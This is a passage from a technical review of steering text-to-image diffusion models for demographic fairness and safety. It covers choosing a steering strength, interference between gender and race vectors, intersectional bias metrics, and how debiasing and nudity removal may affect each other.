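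A reference set with the same gender mix as the images being scored would help separate the two explanations. If women make up 10% of the unsteered images and 50% of the steered ones, a researcher could compare the unsteered images with photographs of which 10% show women, and the steered images with photographs of which 50% do. Any remaining difference in FID would be less likely to come from the gender mix. Kim and colleagues match their reference set to the target shares in one experiment, but FID measured against that set still falls when a model gets closer to the target.

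### Choosing a strength

d'Audiffret and colleagues found a good reason to set limits before looking for the best score. In an early experiment, they used several diversity terms without fairness guidance and measured how far the images were from a set of unusual real faces. The strongest setting of one term reduced this distance from 124 to 28, but the images had visible artefacts. Precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, had fallen from 0.97 to 0.77. The researchers therefore considered only settings with a precision of at least 0.95. The same term's best permitted distance was 101, which made it the worst of the four they compared.

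An operator can use the same approach to choose a steering strength:

1. Set the target shares, the acceptable error, and separate limits on the loss of prompt alignment and image quality. For safety steering, set a maximum unsafe rate instead of target shares.
2. Collect prompts like those users write. Include prompts to steer, prompts that already specify the attribute, and unrelated prompts. For safety, add harmless prompts close to the boundary. Set aside some of each for a final test.
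3. Generate unsteered images at the lowest, default and highest guidance scales that users can choose.
4. Repeat with the same seeds at several strengths, roughly doubling each time. Test each direction separately, since "man" and "woman" may need different strengths.
5. For each strength, record how often the picture shows the assigned group, along with alignment, quality, variety within each group and the share of ruined images. Examine the hardest prompts individually.
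6. Discard every strength that exceeds a limit. Of those that remain, choose the lowest one that meets the target.
7. Test that strength once on the prompts set aside, with new seeds and enough images to detect the error allowed in step 1.

If some prompts need a much higher strength than others, the operator can store a separate value for them. If no strength meets both the target and the limits, the operator needs to change the vector or the layers it is applied to.

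Suppose an operator using FairFlow on Stable Diffusion 3 requires an F of at least 0.55 and allows a loss of up to 2% in each fidelity measure. In FairFlow's results, the default strength meets both requirements for gender alone and for race alone. No setting meets them for gender and race together, because even the low strength loses 6% of image quality and reaches an F of only 0.414.

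## Steering for several attributes, and for fairness and safety together

Most of the experiments so far steer for one goal at a time, such as balanced gender or fewer unsafe images. The operator of a public image service would usually want to steer for several at once. The corrections for different goals change the same activations, so one can weaken another.

### Balanced totals with missing combinations

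As noted earlier, separate scores for gender and race can hide missing combinations. Suppose a generator draws 100 people:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| White | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both separate scores are perfect, but over the four combinations, the fairness discrepancy is 0.50.

With equal shares as the target, the squared discrepancy D² over all combinations splits into three parts:

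D² = D_gender²/R + D_race²/G + I²

R is the number of racial groups, G is the number of genders, and I is the imbalance that comes only from how the attributes pair up. In the table, the gender and race terms are 0 and I is 0.50. A paper that reports gender and race separately leaves I out.

Picking gender and race independently for each image is meant to produce equal shares of every combination, but steering must also work equally well for all of them. If some images assigned to "Black woman" show Black men, and equally many assigned to "white man" show white women, the gender and race totals stay balanced even though there are too few Black women and white men.

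### Adding two steering vectors

The simplest way to steer for both attributes is to add both vectors:

h′ = h + α_g s_g + α_r s_r

Steering vectors for different attributes interfere with each other if they overlap. Sreelatha and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 96% of the images for "a Native American person" showed men, so a vector learned from that prompt would probably push images towards "man" as well.

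In an example with invented numbers, the first component of each vector represents "woman" and the second "Black". The vector for "woman" is (1, 0) and the vector for "man" is (−1, 0). The vector for "Black" is (−0.6, 0.8), which also pushes towards "man". Adding the vectors for "woman" and "Black" gives (0.4, 0.8), so less than half of the push towards "woman" remains. Adding those for "man" and "Black" gives (−1.6, 0.8), a stronger push towards "man" than the "man" vector alone. If the "Black" vector were twice as long, the sum for a Black woman would be (−0.2, 1.6), and steering would push the image towards "man".

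Vectors at right angles can also weaken each other if the method restores each activation's original length. In the earlier example, a vector of length 7 added to an activation of length 10 was reduced to 5.7 by rescaling. Adding a second vector of length 7, at right angles to both the activation and the first vector, reduces each vector to 5.0 after rescaling and the original content from 8.2 to 7.1.

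Sreelatha and colleagues added RespoDiff's separately trained gender and race vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows deviation ratios over professions, and FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions.

| Method | Gender | Race | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 0.56 | 14.09 | 31.33 |
| SDisc, gender only | 0.17 | – | 23.59 | 29.94 |
| SDisc, race only | – | 0.23 | 17.47 | 30.27 |
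| SDisc, both | 0.15 | 0.32 | 35.32 | 28.43 |
| RespoDiff, gender only | 0.14 | – | 14.91 | 30.67 |
| RespoDiff, race only | – | 0.16 | 12.82 | 31.02 |
| RespoDiff, both | 0.20 | 0.14 | 14.78 | 29.98 |
| RespoDiff, both, rescaled | 0.15 | 0.16 | – | – |

Combining RespoDiff's gender and race vectors worsened gender balance, raising its ratio from 0.14 to 0.20, a change too large to be due to chance. Race balance did not noticeably worsen. Sreelatha and colleagues suggest that the concept with the larger effect dominates. Multiplying the gender vector by 1.1 and the race vector by 0.9 brought the gender ratio back down to 0.15. With SDisc, race balance worsened instead, so neither attribute is always the weaker one, and an operator would have to find the right scales for each set of vectors.

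Steering for several attributes together can reduce fidelity by more than the sum of the separate losses. RespoDiff's CLIP score on COCO fell by 0.66 points with gender steering, 0.31 with race steering and 1.35 with both. SDisc's FID rose by 9.5 and 3.4 points when the attributes were steered separately and by 21.2 when they were steered together. On the profession prompts, RespoDiff scored 27.12 with combined steering, probably a loss of about 0.4 points from the base model's 27.51 on the standard prompts. The base model's closer score of 27.16 is for the prompts with "successful".

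Sreelatha and colleagues present this as a test of intersectional bias, but they report only separate ratios for gender and race. A generator could achieve their ratios of 0.15 and 0.16 without ever drawing a Black woman.

### FairFlow's results for combinations

Chen and colleagues do measure balance across combinations of gender and race. As reported earlier, FairFlow greatly improved this balance on both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. The next table shows how much fidelity the images lost relative to the base model.

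| Model and target | Loss of prompt alignment | Loss of image quality |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, gender | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev, race | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, both | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, gender | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, race | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, both | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Steering for both attributes reduced fidelity more than steering for one did on each model, and image quality fell much more on Stable Diffusion 3. The steering strength may explain part of this difference, because Chen and colleagues lowered it for joint steering on FLUX.1-dev but not on Stable Diffusion 3.

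Joint steering also reduced fidelity on unrelated prompts. On 200 COCO captions, the combined fidelity score, which is 1 for the base model, fell to 0.976 on FLUX.1-dev and 0.943 on Stable Diffusion 3. Steering for gender or race alone kept the score at 0.990 or higher.

FairFlow was also not the best method for joint steering on Stable Diffusion 3, where Weak Guidance had a slightly higher fairness score F (0.508 vs. 0.494), better alignment and much better image quality (0.739 vs. 0.670).

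The joint scores imply that Chen and colleagues either pooled occupations, with the drawback described earlier, or used fewer than twelve groups. DeepFace's six racial labels make twelve combinations with gender, but each occupation has only six images. If they had scored each occupation separately over all twelve combinations, F could not have exceeded 0.45.

### Keeping the directions apart

Another option is to train the vectors so that they don't overlap. *FairGen* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method for Stable Diffusion 2.1. It is unrelated to the latent-guidance method of the same name discussed earlier. For each demographic group, it attaches a small adapter to every cross-attention layer. A layer that normally computes Wx then computes

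y = Wx + (q · x) p

Here x is the layer's input, and p and q are trained vectors. The vector p acts as a steering vector, and q · x sets its strength for each input. Training moves the network's prediction for an occupation partway towards its prediction for the group, much as RespoDiff's first loss does. At generation time, the method picks a group at random and switches on that group's adapter.

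To steer for several attributes, training adds a penalty for overlap with the adapters already trained:

L = L_guidance + γ · Σ_i (P_i × P_t + Q_i × Q_t)

P_t and Q_t contain the vectors p and q of the adapter in training, P_i and Q_i contain those of earlier adapters, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example above, the penalty would turn the "Black" vector from (−0.6, 0.8) towards (0, 1), which doesn't change gender. Later layers can still mix the two attributes, so having vectors at right angles in one layer doesn't guarantee that the attributes are independent in the picture.

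With the penalty, the joint fairness discrepancy fell from the base model's 0.214 to 0.047. Without it, the discrepancy fell only to 0.143, and the CLIP score was 0.29 instead of 0.36. The penalty therefore accounts for more than half of the reduction in discrepancy. Yet *FairGen*'s supplement reports, without giving figures, that "strict orthogonality is not essential for strong debiasing". This is compatible with the measured results if debiasing can tolerate a little overlap but not unrestricted overlap. Jiang and colleagues suggest applying the penalty only to attributes that interfere with each other.

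It isn't clear what the joint score measures. The base model's separate discrepancies are 0.424 for gender and 0.384 for race, with four racial groups. According to the formula at the start of this section, its discrepancy over the eight combinations must then be at least

√(0.424²/4 + 0.384²/2) = 0.34

The reported 0.214 is lower, so it must come from different images or a different calculation. The image-quality results are also hard to interpret because *FairGen* treats higher scores on BRISQUE, an automatic quality measure, as better, although lower scores normally indicate better quality.

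In a further test, the discrepancy rose only from 0.041 for gender alone to 0.045 for gender, race, age and body type together. But those four attributes have 72 combinations, each with a target share of only 1.4%. If the score covers all 72, a discrepancy of 0.045 means that a typical combination misses its target by about 38% of that target, compared with about 6% for gender alone. If the score instead averages the four attributes, it doesn't measure the combinations.

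An operator could also treat every combination as a separate group, with its own vector or text description. This avoids adding vectors, but two genders, four racial groups and three age groups would require 24 directions, compared with nine when each attribute is steered separately. d'Audiffret and colleagues show that their method, Debias Anything, can steer towards a combination described in one sentence, such as a dark-skinned woman with sunglasses. In their tests of Balancing Act, the version that fixes each face's gender and race worked, but the version that sets proportions across a batch didn't reach the target for the combination. They didn't test whether Debias Anything can balance a full set of combinations.

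### Side effects on other attributes

Steering can also unbalance an attribute that the operator didn't intend to change. In the eyeglasses experiment by d'Audiffret and colleagues, the highest steering strength shifted the gender split from 57/43 to 74/26, which raised the gender discrepancy from 0.096 to 0.343.

If one gender wears glasses more often in the training photographs, even a perfect eyeglasses vector would cause part of the shift, but not all of it. The share of faces with glasses rose from 7% to 39%. Even if all the faces with glasses belonged to one gender, and the faces without glasses kept their original gender mix, that gender's share could reach only about 72%. The guidance must therefore also have changed the gender of some faces directly. The researchers give no gender figure for the moderate strength they selected for image quality, so the side effect may be smaller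 in normal use.

Settings and activities can also shift. Sreelatha and colleagues show that adding "female" to a prompt about an engineer often moved the women indoors or put them at laptops, whereas RespoDiff kept more technical surroundings. These are a few selected images, but they illustrate a side effect that a gender score cannot measure.

### Whether debiasing changes the rate of unsafe images

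The overall unsafe rate depends on who appears in the images:

unsafe rate = Σ_g p_g · u_g

where p_g is the share of group g and u_g is the unsafe rate among its images. Debiasing changes the shares. If women are more likely than men to appear in unsafe images, drawing more women raises the overall rate, even if the rate for each group stays the same.

There is some evidence of such differences. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports a test in which Stable Diffusion generated 4,614 images from the captions of real photographs, and its safety filter flagged 36. Women made up 35.04% of the original data but 51.61% of the flagged images. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an image of a woman is about twice as likely to be flagged, and that raising women's share from 10% to 50% would increase the number of flagged images by about 36%.

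However, 51.61% is 16 out of 31, so the comparison seems to be based on 31 images with a gender label. Chance alone would produce at least 16 women about 4% of the time. The filter may also be more likely to flag women than men in similar pictures.

For each of 50 countries, Schramowski and colleagues searched LAION-2B-en, Stable Diffusion's initial training data, for the 100 images closest to the country's name followed by "body". Over 90% of the images for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 22%. Stable Diffusion also generated mostly explicit nudity for "japanese" and "asian", but not for "u.s. american" or "nigerian". The word "body" makes such images more likely, so the effect is probably much weaker for "a photo of a doctor". Still, a vector that pushes towards "Asian" could also push somewhat towards nudity, which a race score would not detect.

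The pattern also depends on the type of harm and the wording of the prompt. In a manual review of images from several Stable Diffusion models, *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that the nude people were mostly white, while people with darker skin appeared more often in violent and gory images. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) had people rate generated images for sexualised content. Images from negatively worded prompts received higher ratings regardless of gender, although the size of the effect differed between genders. A fair comparison of unsafe rates between groups must therefore use the same prompts for each.

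These studies examined unsteered models. They give reasons to expect that debiasing affects safety, but they don't measure the effect.

### Whether safety steering changes who appears

Safety methods can also treat groups differently. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) compares nudity-removal methods on the I2P prompts and reports that nearly all of them removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. The paper attributes this to Stable Diffusion mostly associating the word "nudity" with women, so a method that targets the word learns a mainly female concept. The comparison counts exposed body parts, so it doesn't show whether fewer women appeared in the pictures.

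A nudity steering vector could have that effect if it also points partly towards "woman". Suppose s = (0.8, 0.6), where the first component is nudity and the second is "woman". With CASteer's correction, the activation for a clothed woman at (0, 5) would score 3 and move to (−4.8, 1.4), losing most of its "woman" component. The activation for a clothed man at (0, −5) would have a negative score and stay unchanged. The numbers are invented, but they show how a method that protects harmless images on average could still alter images of women more than images of men.

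One possible remedy is to build the vector from equal numbers of prompt pairs about men and women, such as "a naked man" and "a man". If the model follows the prompts, both sides of each pair then have the same gender. This might also improve the removal of male nudity. Another option is to subtract the demographic component from the safety vector, as EquiSteer does with activations.

### Steering for both goals at once

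None of the experiments on RespoDiff, FairFlow, *FairGen* or Debias Anything steers for fairness and safety together and measures both results. RespoDiff comes closest because it has vectors for both purposes, but Sreelatha and colleagues test them separately, without reporting unsafe rates in the fairness tests or demographic shares in the safety tests. Because RespoDiff's gender and race vectors interfere with each other, adding the safety vectors may also require further tuning.

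A direct test would generate images from the same prompts and seeds with no steering, with fairness steering, with safety steering and with both. It would measure the share of every demographic combination, the unsafe rate within each group, and fidelity. Ordinary prompts require a large sample because they rarely produce unsafe images. If the normal rate is 1%, a study needs about 7,700 images per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. Detecting the same rise within each group requires that many images of each group. Adversarial prompts produce more unsafe images and need smaller samples, but the results don't show how steering affects ordinary requests, such as one for a picture of a doctor.
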